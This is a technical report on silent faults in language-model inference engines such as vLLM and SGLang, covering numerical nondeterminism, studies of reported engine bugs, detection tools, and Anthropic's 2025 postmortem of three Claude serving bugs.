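# Bugs in inference engines that silently change how a language model behaves, and how to detect them

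## How a language model is served and what an engine fault is

A large language model consists of weights, which are numbers produced by training, and a description of the arithmetic that combines them with a text. An inference engine, such as vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp or TensorRT-LLM, is the software that loads the weights and turns requests into output text. The weights stay fixed while the model is in service, but developers revise the engine, and operators configure it differently and run it on different chips. A defect in the engine can make the model less accurate, odder or less safe without any change to the weights, and every request may still complete without an error. To find such a defect and distinguish it from a change in the model, one needs to know what happens between a user's message and the reply.

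### The path of a request

A chat application sends the engine a list of messages and may also send descriptions of tools the model can use, such as a function that looks up the weather. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model only continues a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its vocabulary. The chat template is the set of rules that turns the messages and tools into that sequence, with control tokens to mark the speakers. These rules can differ even between models that come from the same base model, as Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B do. If the engine leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, a model that needs it may continue the user's question instead of answering it. The engine reports no error, because any sequence of tokens is valid input.

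The tokenizer replaces the text with token numbers. Some tokenizers also add a start marker, so if the template has already added one, the model receives two. Hugging Face warns that such duplicates hurt performance.

Gordic's *Inside vLLM* describes how the vLLM engine generates a reply. The engine first runs the model once over the whole prompt, a phase called prefill, which produces the first token of the reply. It then runs the model again for each further token, a phase called decode. The engine may split a long prompt into chunks and prefill them in successive steps so that other requests aren't held up. Each token carries a number for its position in the text. If a bug restarted the count at a chunk boundary, the computation would run as usual, but on a prompt with the wrong word order.

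During prefill, the engine stores intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. vLLM divides this cache into blocks of 16 tokens by default. When two prompts begin with the same tokens, the engine can reuse full blocks from the first prompt for the second. It finds them by a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the previous block's hash, the tokens in the block and some metadata, including the identity of any adapter (a small set of extra weights for a special purpose). If the hash left out the adapter's identity, a request could reuse keys and values that a different adapter had produced from the same tokens.

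During decode, the GPU must load all the weights to compute one token for one user, so engines process many requests together in a batch. vLLM joins their sequences end to end into one, and uses position numbers and an attention mask to keep each request attending only to its own tokens. A mask that is off by one position would let another user's text influence the answer about San Francisco, without delaying either reply.

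The arithmetic happens in kernels, small programs that each carry out one mathematical operation on the GPU. An engine has several kernels for the same operation and chooses among them based on batch size, number format and chip. A faulty kernel can return an array of the right shape with wrong but plausible numbers. The fault may appear only at certain batch sizes, so a developer who tries a single request can miss it.

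At the end of each pass, a matrix multiplication produces the logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. If the application requires a fixed format for the arguments of get_weather, the engine sets the logit of every token that would break that format to minus infinity. vLLM stores which tokens are allowed as bits, with 32 tokens to an integer. If a bug shifts these bits by one place, the engine can forbid the highest-scoring token and allow its neighbour in the vocabulary, yet still return a reply.

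Sampling turns the logits into one token. The temperature T sets how strongly the choice favours high scores: a token with logit ℓᵢ gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\ell_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/T}}$$

For three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The first token's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at 2. A temperature of zero means greedy decoding, which always takes the top token. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. vLLM's built-in defaults are a temperature of 1.0, plus a top-p of 1.0 and a top-k of 0, which turn both filters off. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that most modern engines then pick a token by adding random noise, scaled by the temperature, to each remaining logit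 and taking the largest sum; a seed fixes the noise.

The order of these operations affects which tokens the engine can choose. With the three tokens above, a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 2, an engine that filters first keeps two tokens, because they hold 91% of the probability at temperature 1. An engine that applies the temperature first keeps all three, because the top two then hold only 81%. An engine that doesn't follow its documented order will sometimes emit a token that the settings should have excluded, and no single reply will look like an error.

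The engine converts the chosen tokens back into text and stops at an end marker, a length limit or a stop string the caller specified. By default, vLLM also strips special tokens from the text. This suits a chat window, but some models use special tokens to mark tool calls, and stripping removes those tokens before the next step can use them.

That step is the tool-call parser, which finds a call in the model's text and passes it to the application in structured form. vLLM's *Tool Calling* lists separate parsers for many model families, and the operator selects one with a flag when starting the server. Unless the request turns on strict enforcement, the parser works on raw text, and the arguments may be malformed. A parser for the wrong family may miss the call and pass the text on as an ordinary answer. The weather function then never runs, the user sees a strange line of code, and the application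 records that the model did not use its tool.

The weights are used only in the middle of this path. They determine the logits for a given sequence of tokens, but only in exact arithmetic. They don't determine which tokens the engine feeds in, how it rounds, how it picks from the logits or how it processes the resulting text. Two services with identical weights can behave differently for any of these reasons.

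### Why correct engines disagree

Some of the difference comes from rounding, not from anyone's mistake. Computers hold fractions as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation. This makes addition non-associative, meaning that (a + b) + c may not equal a + (b + c). *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in BF16, a 16-bit format commonly used for language models. Just above 1, BF16 values are 1/128, or about 0.0078, apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is slightly more than half a step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 first gives a result that rounds back to 1.0, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0 again. In FP32, the 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

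An engine can add the same numbers in a different order on different occasions, which Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes to changes in batch size. When there are few requests, a kernel may split one long sum among several processor cores and then combine the parts. When there are many, each core can do whole sums by itself. The way the engine groups the additions for one user therefore depends on how many other users there are at that moment. *LLM-42* (2026) gives the same explanation and adds that the small differences spread through later layers and later tokens. Another common explanation, which Yuan and colleagues share, is the scheduling of parallel GPU threads. However, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU a thousand times gives results that are identical to the last bit. This seems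 to be enough evidence against thread timing as the main cause, and the variations with GPU type, GPU count and batch size that Yuan and colleagues measured fit the batch explanation equally well.

Drifts of this size change the text only where two tokens are almost tied. In one run that Yuan and colleagues recorded, the token "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding produced a different word in each run. Each token becomes input for the next, so the two runs then continue from different text, and their outputs can become very different.

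Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The thousand answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all thousand answers were identical throughout.

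The number format has a similar effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same weights and prompts on the same hardware in BF16 and in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps. Between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and the benchmark. On a small model, 59 of 100 mathematics prompts diverged. The median gap between the top two logits at the point of divergence was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases they were exactly tied. Among prompts that did not diverge, the median gap at the matched position was about 5.9, far larger than the rounding disturbance, which Du and colleagues put at roughly 0.026.

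These figures are consistent with a seemingly opposite finding. When Karvonen and colleagues replayed a service's output on a trusted engine with the same seed, over 98% of tokens matched. They fed the trusted engine the service's own text at each position, so one mismatch could not cause the next. Two engines that each continue from their own text have no such correction. At 98% agreement per token, if mismatches were independent, only about 13% of 100-token answers would match in full.

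Numerical noise can change a model's text without making it worse. Du and colleagues compared BF16 and FP16 runs of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a set of programming problems. The two runs produced identical tokens in 26.2% of cases, but their programs both passed or both failed in 97.6%. Individual answers can be less stable on other tasks. On grade-school mathematics, a model of the same size and family switched between right and wrong answers on 19% of prompts. Scores on small tests can also vary widely. On a competition set of only 30 problems, Yuan and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points for one reasoning model across twelve hardware and batch settings. Numerical noise has no built-in tendency to make answers worse, but it can make a particular answer wrong or distort a careless comparison between two models.

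### What counts as an engine fault

An engine fault is a defect in the serving software or its configuration that makes output differ from what the weights and stated settings should give. A silent fault is an engine fault that raises no error, so the request appears to succeed. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower term, "silent error", for internal anomalies that the engine fails to detect, and classifies wrong answers as "unexpected output". In this report, a wrong answer returned with a success code is a silent fault.

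Because of numerical noise, the same weights and stated settings can correctly produce a range of outputs. Karvonen and colleagues offer a practical way to set the limits of this range. They specify the weights, number format, temperature, top-p, top-k and seed, then run this specification on several setups they accept as correct, such as different GPUs, and measure how much the outputs differ. Output outside that spread counts as a deviation. The limits depend on which setups one accepts, and accepting setups that differ too much will hide small faults.

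A model may behave differently from what a user expected even when the engine has no fault. Quantization, which stores or computes a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time, reduces accuracy somewhat. If the provider, the company that serves the model, advertises an 8-bit version, the ordinary loss from 8 bits is part of the stated settings, and only a larger loss points to a fault. A developer may also release new weights under an old name. Someone may edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application places before the user's words, or change which documents and tools the application sends. After any of these changes, the engine still computes correctly, but with different weights or input.

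Model substitution occurs when a provider advertises one set of weights and knowingly runs another, perhaps a smaller and cheaper one. This is dishonest, but it is not an engine fault, because the software may work correctly. A customer who sees only text may have trouble telling the two apart, since either can produce output that doesn't match the advertised model.

### Two hard cases

Suppose a provider advertises a model at 16 bits but runs a 4-bit copy without telling anyone. Noise cannot explain the difference in outputs, because Karvonen and colleagues' test separates 4-bit from correct service almost perfectly within 300 output tokens. Whether running the 4-bit copy counts as an engine fault depends on how it came to be used. If the provider chose it to save money, the engine is working as its operator intended, and the case is a substitution. If the provider meant to run 16 bits but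 a wrong flag or file name put the 4-bit copy into service, the configuration has a defect, and the case is a silent fault. Because the outputs are the same in both cases, a customer can show that the service differs from its description but would need the provider's records to establish why. If the provider never stated a precision, the customer has a fair complaint about disclosure but a weak one about a fault.

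A request that doesn't specify a temperature gets a default, which may not be the engine's own. Unless the operator chooses otherwise, vLLM uses the sampling settings that the model's creator recommends, which it reads from a file named generation_config.json that comes with the weights. These defaults can also cancel the effect of a setting that the caller does specify. A discussion on vLLM's issue tracker (2025) concerns Qwen2.5-VL, whose file set top-k to 1 and top-p to 0.001. A top-k of 1 leaves only one candidate token, so a caller who asks for a high temperature still gets greedy decoding.

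An engine that follows its documented rule in this way has no fault, even if the result surprises the caller. It does have a fault if it ignores the file that it is documented to apply, or if a temperature the caller sent never reaches the sampler. If a provider documents a temperature of 0.7 but its servers use 1.0, the fault is in the provider's configuration. If the model's creator put a wrong value in the file, the mistake is in the release and will appear in every engine that applies the file.

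Measurement does not always show whether a difference is a fault. Karvonen and colleagues could reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from the correct 1.0 on Llama 3.1 8B within a few thousand tokens. The same error was harder to detect on Qwen3-30B-A3B when they accepted two GPU types as correct, because harmless differences between the GPUs widened the range of results that counted as correct.

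## What 929 reported engine bugs looked like

A request can go wrong at every step as an engine processes it, but some faults are far more common than others. In June 2025 Liu and colleagues published a classification of 929 bugs in five engines: llama.cpp, vLLM, DeepSpeed, MLC-LLM and TensorRT-LLM.

### The sample

The study started with the 2,488 closed reports that the projects had labelled as bugs on GitHub by 1 December 2024. It drew a random sample from each engine, sized for a 5-point margin of error at 95% confidence, which gave 958 reports in total. It then dropped 29 that were feature requests, user mistakes or threads with too little information, leaving 929.

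Two of the researchers built the categories together from half of the bugs, then labelled the other half separately. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.927 for symptoms and 0.873 for causes. A bug could have more than one symptom or cause, so the symptom counts add up to 932 and the cause counts to 1,053.

### Symptoms

Crashes were the most common symptom (603 cases, or 65%), followed by unexpected output (122, or 13%), features that failed while the engine kept running (107, or 11%), abnormal performance (53, or 6%), hangs (35, or 4%) and "silent errors" (12, or 1%).

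The last figure is small partly because the study defines "silent error" narrowly, leaving out wrong answers. Eight of the twelve silent errors arose during model conversion, when a tool rewrites the weights into an engine's own format. In one, llama.cpp's converter took a broken input file and wrote model files without a warning. Silent errors and unexpected output together make up about 14% of the symptoms.

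Crashes made up 240 (90%) of the 268 symptoms that appeared during installation or model conversion, but only 55% of the 664 that appeared while an engine was loading or serving a model. Another 18% of those 664 were unexpected output.

In 102 of the unexpected-output bugs, the tokens themselves were wrong. Liu and colleagues sorted these by the sign that gave them away:

| Sign | Bugs | Example |
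|---|---|---|
| Garbled characters | 37 | llama.cpp issue 1735: large amounts of garbled text |
| Incoherent text | 20 | llama.cpp issue 3782: meaningless output |
| Output that varies with randomness off | 17 | vLLM issue 590: different tokens from the original model |
| Abnormal length | 15 | vLLM issue 9448: output of abnormal length |
| Repetition | 13 | DeepSpeed issue 4903: the letter "e" over and over |

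A reader can spot four of the five signs from the reply alone, and those four account for 85 of the 102 bugs. The fifth, varying output, requires comparing two runs. It is also the weakest evidence, because numerical noise can make two correct engines diverge. Issue 590, however, was a real fault in vLLM's rotary position embedding, the calculation that gives the model word order. None of the five signs fits a fluent reply of normal length that is wrong, and a user who gets one will probably blame the model.

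### Causes

Faulty functional code, the code that does the engine's own work, caused the most cases, 432 (41%). These include 184 incorrectly implemented algorithms and 75 misused APIs, where one piece of code calls another wrongly. Environment problems, such as an incompatible chip or library version, caused 301 cases (29%). Configuration problems caused 242 (23%), including 17 precision mismatches. Input and output handling caused 41 (4%); in one of these, llama.cpp split the word "china" into the wrong tokens. Resource management, which includes the KV cache, caused 37 (4%).

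The mix of causes is quite different for crashes and for wrong output:

| Cause | Crashes | Unexpected output |
|---|---|---|
| Functional code | 245 | 88 |
| Environment | 237 | 15 |
| Configuration | 153 | 26 |
| Input and output | 16 | 13 |
| Resources | 22 | 3 |

Faults in functional code account for 61% of unexpected output and 36% of crashes. Environment problems account for 10% of unexpected output and 35% of crashes. This is expected, because a missing library usually stops a program, while a wrong formula still returns a number. Input and output faults are rare, but nearly a third of them led to unexpected output, a higher rate than for any other group. When a running engine produces strange text, it therefore makes sense to suspect the computation first and the text handling second.

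### Bugs missing from the count

A bug entered this sample only if someone noticed and reported it, and the developers then labelled and closed the report. A drop of a few points in accuracy is easier to miss than a crash. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GitHub reports may introduce bias, and respond that they collected a large number of them, but a larger sample from the same source still leaves out the bugs that nobody noticed. Excluding open reports probably adds to the bias, since faults that are hard to diagnose stay open longest.

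The pooled percentages also give small projects extra weight. vLLM supplied 48% of the eligible reports but only 31% of the final bugs. This may not matter much for symptoms, because the engines' symptom distributions correlate at above 0.9, though a high correlation is easy to get when crashes are the most common symptom in every engine. A more serious limit is the data's age, since they stop in 2024 and don't include SGLang, which is now widely used.

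A study of fixes rather than reports also includes bugs that developers found themselves. *The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 313 fixes made during 2024, 83 in vLLM and 230 in Hugging Face Transformers, a library that engine developers often use as a reference implementation. The software ran but gave incorrect results in 37% of the Transformers bugs and 43% of the vLLM bugs. One vLLM bug could corrupt output when the maximum text length was not a multiple of the cache's block size.

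The closest comparison in the five-engine study is the serving phase, where unexpected output, failed features and silent errors together make up 33%. The gap is in the direction that under-reporting would produce, but it is only suggestive because the categories don't match exactly.

API misuse was the leading cause in Jiang and colleagues' data, at 32% in Transformers, 48% in vLLM and 36% overall. This seems to conflict with the earlier count, in which API misuse made up only 75 of 1,053 causes. Much of the difference may come from how each team defined its categories, because Jiang and colleagues also count a missing check before a call as misuse. Among their 120 cases of incorrect results, algorithm errors were the most common cause, with 46 cases, followed by API misuse with 40. In both studies, badly implemented algorithms were a major source of wrong output.

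Text handling stands out more in reports from people who run open models themselves. In *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 705 failures reported to the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen projects before 23 April 2025. The study includes user mistakes and problems during fine-tuning (further training of a model), so many of the failures were not engine faults. Crashes were again the most common, at 61%. Incorrect behaviour made up 34%, including 94 cases of meaningless text and 46 of repetition. Defects in the tokenizer or other text processing caused 51 failures, of which 41 were incorrect behaviour and the other 10 were crashes. Most of the 51 involved control tokens.

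Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, studied only silent faults and found a different mix of symptoms. They searched the vLLM and SGLang trackers for words such as "accuracy" and "garbage" and analysed 70 resolved cases. The most common symptom, at 44%, was text that looked valid but scored worse on benchmarks, a kind of failure that the five signs leave out. Because the search selected for quality problems, this figure doesn't measure their share of all bugs.

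In one of these cases, Gemma 3's accuracy on HellaSwag, a commonsense reasoning benchmark, dropped by nearly 30% under vLLM. The engine had applied a sliding window, which limits a layer to nearby tokens, to every layer instead of only some. The same bug affected the model's answer to a question about the price of a food order. With the reference implementation, the model correctly answered $29. With vLLM, it priced the items at $15, $3 and $2, then added 15 + 15 + 15 and got $100. Developers spent months on wrong diagnoses before they found the cause.

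The engine's general framework caused 31% of these bugs, model-specific code 26% and kernels about 24%. The remaining 19% were rounding problems without any logical mistake, so the boundary between numerical noise and a fault is not always clear in practice.

### Why existing tests miss them

Both Transformers and vLLM have large test suites, but Jiang and colleagues found that only 14 of the 230 Transformers bugs (6%) made a test fail when they entered the code. This figure somewhat understates how well the tests work, because bugs that tests catch before the code is merged don't need a later fix and so aren't in the sample.

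To find out why the tests missed the others, they ran the tests against 139 of the bugs. In 45 cases, no test called the faulty function. In 58, a test called it but not under the conditions that triggered the bug; for example, one test of a model's forward pass ran only with the cache turned off. In the other 36, the tests ran all the faulty code and still passed.

An oracle is the rule a test uses to decide whether a result is correct, and those 36 had a weak one. One bug in the MBart model replaced its embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) with a type that lacked a scaling factor. The test checked the size of the new embeddings and some basic input and output, but not whether the embeddings were still scaled.

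About a fifth of vLLM's tests compare two implementations or configurations, often with Transformers as the reference. These comparisons are stronger than size checks, but they can miss an error that vLLM shares with Transformers.

### Automatic search and diagnosis

The five signs can serve as test oracles. Liu and colleagues tried this on llama.cpp by generating combinations of settings and checking for crashes, garbling, incoherence, inconsistency, abnormal length and repetition. They found two new bugs, one causing output of the wrong length and the other causing a crash, and the developers fixed both.

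A search over settings will miss faults that occur only with several users at once. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, built a tool called GRIEF to find these faults. Fuzzing means running a program on many altered inputs to see what breaks. GRIEF alters timed schedules of requests by shifting the timing, cancelling some requests or joining parts of different schedules.

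When something looks wrong, GRIEF replays the schedule with greedy decoding and finds the first token that differs. If the original token is still almost as likely as the new one, the tool attributes the difference to rounding. It treats a large gap in probability as evidence of a fault.

GRIEF found 15 potential vulnerabilities in eight-hour campaigns on vLLM and SGLang, and developers have confirmed 10. Two are listed in CVE, the public register of security flaws. The published breakdown by type covers only 13. Seven of those were corrupted state or failures to keep requests apart, and developers confirmed all seven.

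Zhao and colleagues tested one confirmed KV cache bug by giving Qwen3-8B mathematics questions. They ran each question alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggered the bug. The answers were stable in the first two conditions. In the third, affected questions usually got fluent, well-structured replies that differed from those the model gave when the question ran alone, and the server reported no error. Changing the triggering request's text to something unrelated left each corrupted reply bit-for-bit identical. The trigger therefore seems to disturb the cache without passing on its text, although the paper also describes one symptom as a value copied from another request.

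After detecting a fault, engineers still have to locate it. Tools that locate failures in ordinary web services are of limited help. *Beyond Microservices* (Scheinert, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 such methods on a language model service with deliberately injected faults, and those that follow a request's path mostly failed. The methods also depend on monitoring data such as delays and error logs, which a silent fault may leave unchanged.

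EKKA, the tool that Gu and colleagues built, compares the computation itself. It starts from a known complaint and runs the same prompt through the suspect engine and a reference implementation. A language model matches the corresponding components and writes code to put their intermediate results into the same shape. For each pair, EKKA then calculates an error ratio:

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert_2}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert_2 + \epsilon}$$

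Here X_T is the suspect engine's result, and X_R and Y_R are the reference's results at low and full precision. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The denominator measures ordinary rounding error, so a ratio near 1 means the engine is no further off than the reference at low precision. In tests on nine bugs, 99% of correct components stayed below about 1.4, while the faulty ones ranged from 3.1 to more than 1,000. EKKA looks for the first component after which the ratio stays above 1.5, because a single spike may only mean EKKA misaligned the results.

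On 17 known bugs, EKKA ranked the faulty component among its top three candidates in 80% of single attempts and cost about $30 per case. It also diagnosed four open cases, all confirmed by the developers, though one is also among the 17. In another of the four, Gemma 3 had lost accuracy on school mathematics because vLLM left out the start marker. EKKA needs a correct reference and a difference that recurs on every run, so Gu and colleagues consider it less suitable for concurrency bugs, which GRIEF searches for.

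## Claude in 2025: misrouted requests, corrupted tokens and a faulty token selector

The bugs counted so far were in open-source engines, where anyone can read the code and the bug reports. Companies that serve closed models rarely describe their faults in such detail. Anthropic, which develops Claude, did so after users had complained for weeks that the models had become worse. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September 2025, traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that serve the models.

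Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers use the models through Anthropic's own Claude API or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic wants every customer to get the same quality on any chip, but each kind of chip needs its own optimizations, so a change can break Claude on one kind of chip without affecting the others.

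| | Misrouted requests | Corrupted tokens | Faulty token selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (2025) | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August |
| Models | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; suspected on Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Platforms | Claude API, Bedrock, Vertex AI | Claude API, on TPUs | Claude API, on TPUs |
| End | Fix from 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September | 28 August on both Opus models, 2 September on Sonnet 4 | 4 September on Haiku 3.5, 12 September on Opus 3 |

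The corrupted tokens and the faulty token selector were separate bugs with different causes. The corruption made unlikely tokens likely, while the faulty selector could remove the most likely token. The two are easy to confuse because they began at almost the same time on the same kind of server and both affected the choice of the next token.

### Short requests on long-context servers

In August 2025 Anthropic was preparing a context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of one million tokens for Sonnet 4 and had configured some servers for it. On 5 August a routing error began sending ordinary requests to those servers, at first about 0.8% of all Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests over the available servers, and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the one-million-token servers. In the worst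 hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

Anthropic doesn't explain why a short request gets a worse answer from a long-context server. One possible reason is position scaling. Operators can compress a model's position numbers so that it can process texts longer than those in its training. Some engines then apply the same compression to every request, which can make answers to short ones worse. It is not publicly known whether Anthropic's servers did this. Even if each server computed exactly what its configuration prescribed, the fault would still count as an engine fault, because the request was sent to a server with the wrong configuration.

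About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. This could happen even if only a small share of requests were misrouted, because one coding session can involve dozens of requests. If each request had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, a user who made 45 requests would have had about a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong type of server.

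The requests were not independent, because the routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tended to go to the server that had handled the earlier one. One programmer could therefore have a whole session of poor answers while a colleague noticed nothing. The 30% figure counts a user with a single misrouted message the same as a user with hundreds, and Anthropic has not published how many misrouted messages each affected user had.

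Customers of the cloud services were much less exposed. On Bedrock, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own platform by 16 September. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), had already listed the bug as resolved on 9 September.

### Thai and Chinese characters in English answers

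On 25 August Anthropic deployed a misconfiguration to the TPU servers behind the Claude API. A speed optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear given the context. The answer to an English question might contain the Thai greeting "สวัสดี" partway through, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic hasn't published how the optimization produced these probabilities, so outsiders know less about this bug than about the faulty selector.

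Anthropic notes that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A reply with one Thai word in it may still reach the right answer and pass a benchmark. But a single wrong token in a computer program can stop it from running.

This bug probably led to Anthropic's first public notice, in late August, which Simon Willison quotes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. Anthropic said that for 56.5 hours, from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 UTC on 28 August, some Opus 4.1 requests had received worse answers, malformed responses or faulty tool calls. It blamed a rollout of its inference software, which it had reversed for Opus 4.1 and was reversing for Opus 4.

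The postmortem doesn't mention this notice, but the models and dates match those of the corruption bug. If the notice describes that bug, Sonnet 4 kept producing corrupted tokens for about five days after Anthropic removed the faulty change from its largest models.

### How two precisions disagreed about the top token

The problem with the faulty selector dates back to December 2024, when engineers found that the TPU version of Claude's sampling code occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, although it should always choose that token at that setting. They added a workaround for this case but didn't find the cause until August 2025.

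Claude's models compute next-token probabilities in BF16. The TPU's vector processor, which handles operations other than large matrix multiplications, works natively in FP32. XLA, the compiler that translates the program into TPU instructions, can therefore save time by running some operations in FP32. The xla_allow_excess_precision setting permits this and is on by default in Google's source code for XLA. The extra precision is normally harmless, but it causes problems when one part of a program compares an FP32 value with a copy that another part has rounded to BF16.

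This invented example, which does not use Anthropic's code, shows how a token can disappear. Suppose two tokens have logits of 12.03 and 12.01, and all others are far lower. BF16 keeps seven binary digits after the leading 1, and a tutorial from PyTorch, a machine learning library, demonstrates that the eighth is lost. BF16 values between 8 and 16 are therefore 0.0625 (1/16) apart, so both logits round to 12.0.

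Suppose the program finds the maximum in FP32, which gives 12.03, and then keeps every token whose BF16 logit is at least that high. Since 12.0 is less than 12.03, it keeps no tokens, and the top token is lost. Using the same precision for both steps would avoid this. With FP32, the program would correctly keep only the token at 12.03, while with BF16 it would keep both tokens, which is imprecise but harmless.

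Mixing precisions can also make two steps rank different tokens first. A step that ranks the tokens in FP32 puts the token at 12.03 first. In BF16 the two scores are tied, so a step that uses BF16 may choose the token at 12.01 because it comes earlier in the vocabulary.

In Anthropic's system, operations that should have agreed on the most probable token ran at different numerical precisions. The resulting rounding differences sometimes removed that token from consideration entirely, whereas ordinary numerical noise only swaps nearly tied tokens.

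This mismatch arose because Anthropic's sampling code relied on a consistency between operations that the XLA compiler setting doesn't guarantee. On 11 August 2025 Anthropic's engineers merged a change containing a minimal program that reproduced the problem, and they concluded that the setting worked as intended.

### The bug that the workaround had hidden

On 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates), Anthropic deployed a rewrite of its sampling code. The rewrite corrected the precision mismatch and changed how the engine handled tokens close to the top-p limit. The engineers believed they had fixed the root cause, so they also removed the December workaround, which had been hiding a separate bug, in an operation called approximate top-k.

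Claude usually samples with a top-p of 0.99 or 0.999, so the engine has to find the most probable tokens in the vocabulary. Each model runs across tens of chips or more, and the chips have to coordinate to sort their results. Exact sorting is slow on hardware designed for matrix multiplication, so *TPU-KNN* (Chern, Hechtman and colleagues, 2022) introduced a faster method for Google's chips that allows a few errors.

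The method divides the values into L bins and keeps only the largest value in each. An optional second step sorts these survivors exactly and returns the top k. A value that belongs in the top k gets lost only if a larger one falls into the same bin. If the top k values land in the bins at random, the expected share of them that have a bin to themselves is

$$\left(\frac{L-1}{L}\right)^{k-1}$$

Chern and colleagues use this share as a slightly low estimate of recall, the fraction of the true top k that the method finds. *Faster Approximate Top-K* (2025) explains that the version in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, uses the formula to choose enough bins for the recall the programmer wants. The default target is 95%, which takes about 761 bins for the top 40 tokens.

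With 761 bins, the 40th most probable token has about a 5% chance of sharing a bin with a more probable one. For the second most probable token, the chance is 1 in 761. The method can't lose the most probable token unless another ties with it exactly, because no token in its bin is more probable. Anthropic considered the method safe because it mostly loses tokens that the sampler would seldom choose.

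The errors Anthropic saw in August were far worse than these. At certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results, and the most probable token could be missing. The same code gave correct results on CPUs. Anthropic attributes the failure to a miscompilation, in which the compiler turns a correct program into incorrect machine instructions.

Dropping the most likely token does the most damage when the model is nearly certain. Suppose a line of code needs a closing bracket, and the model gives the bracket a probability of 98%. If the selector drops the bracket, the request still finishes normally, but the engine has to choose among the tokens that shared the other 2%, most of which would break the program.

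The bug was also hard to reproduce because its appearance depended on which operations ran before and after the selector, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A compiler often optimizes neighbouring operations together, so adding a diagnostic may change the instructions that contain the fault.

Anthropic first observed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there. It later noticed complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with the same bug and reversed the change there too. After a long investigation it could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but it reversed the change as a precaution. On 9 September, however, the incident log had listed Sonnet 4 as affected.

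While working on the problem, the engineers found that exact top-k was no longer as slow as it had been, so they switched to it. They also moved some more operations to FP32 and began working with the XLA team on a compiler fix. Exact selection can include slightly different tokens near the top-p limit, so Anthropic advises that users may, in rare cases, need to readjust top-p.

### Why it took weeks to find the bugs

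Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers. It also uses canary releases, in which a small group of users gets a change first. None of these checks revealed the decline that users were reporting.

Part of the reason is that the affected share was small for most of August. If misrouting made Claude fail 20 more tasks in every hundred, the average score would fall by only 0.16 percentage points with 0.8% of requests misrouted, and by 3.2 points in the worst hour. Anthropic acknowledges that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, and a drop of 0.16 points would be invisible in most of them.

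An evaluation can also miss a bug because of where it runs. If engineers send benchmark questions straight to a correctly configured server, the questions never pass through a faulty router. A canary release can miss bugs too, because a small group may not produce the batch sizes at which the token selector fails. Engineers also use canary releases to test only the changes they think worth testing for quality, and a routine load-balancing adjustment made the misrouting much worse.

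Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these early reports from the usual level of complaints. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* describes programmers who found that Claude did not follow its own plans or gave false accounts of the changes it had made to their code. In reply, other users blamed long conversations and growing codebases.

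People had doubted such complaints before. In 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 worse, OpenAI denied any major change, and many people concluded that the novelty was wearing off. After similar complaints about Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic's Jason Clinton said, in a statement that Willison reproduces, that the model file never changed and that every server ran exactly the same software. His argument depends on both claims. By August 2025, Claude ran on three kinds of chip with different optimizations, and some servers had a different configuration for long texts, so an unchanged model file no longer ruled out a change in behaviour.

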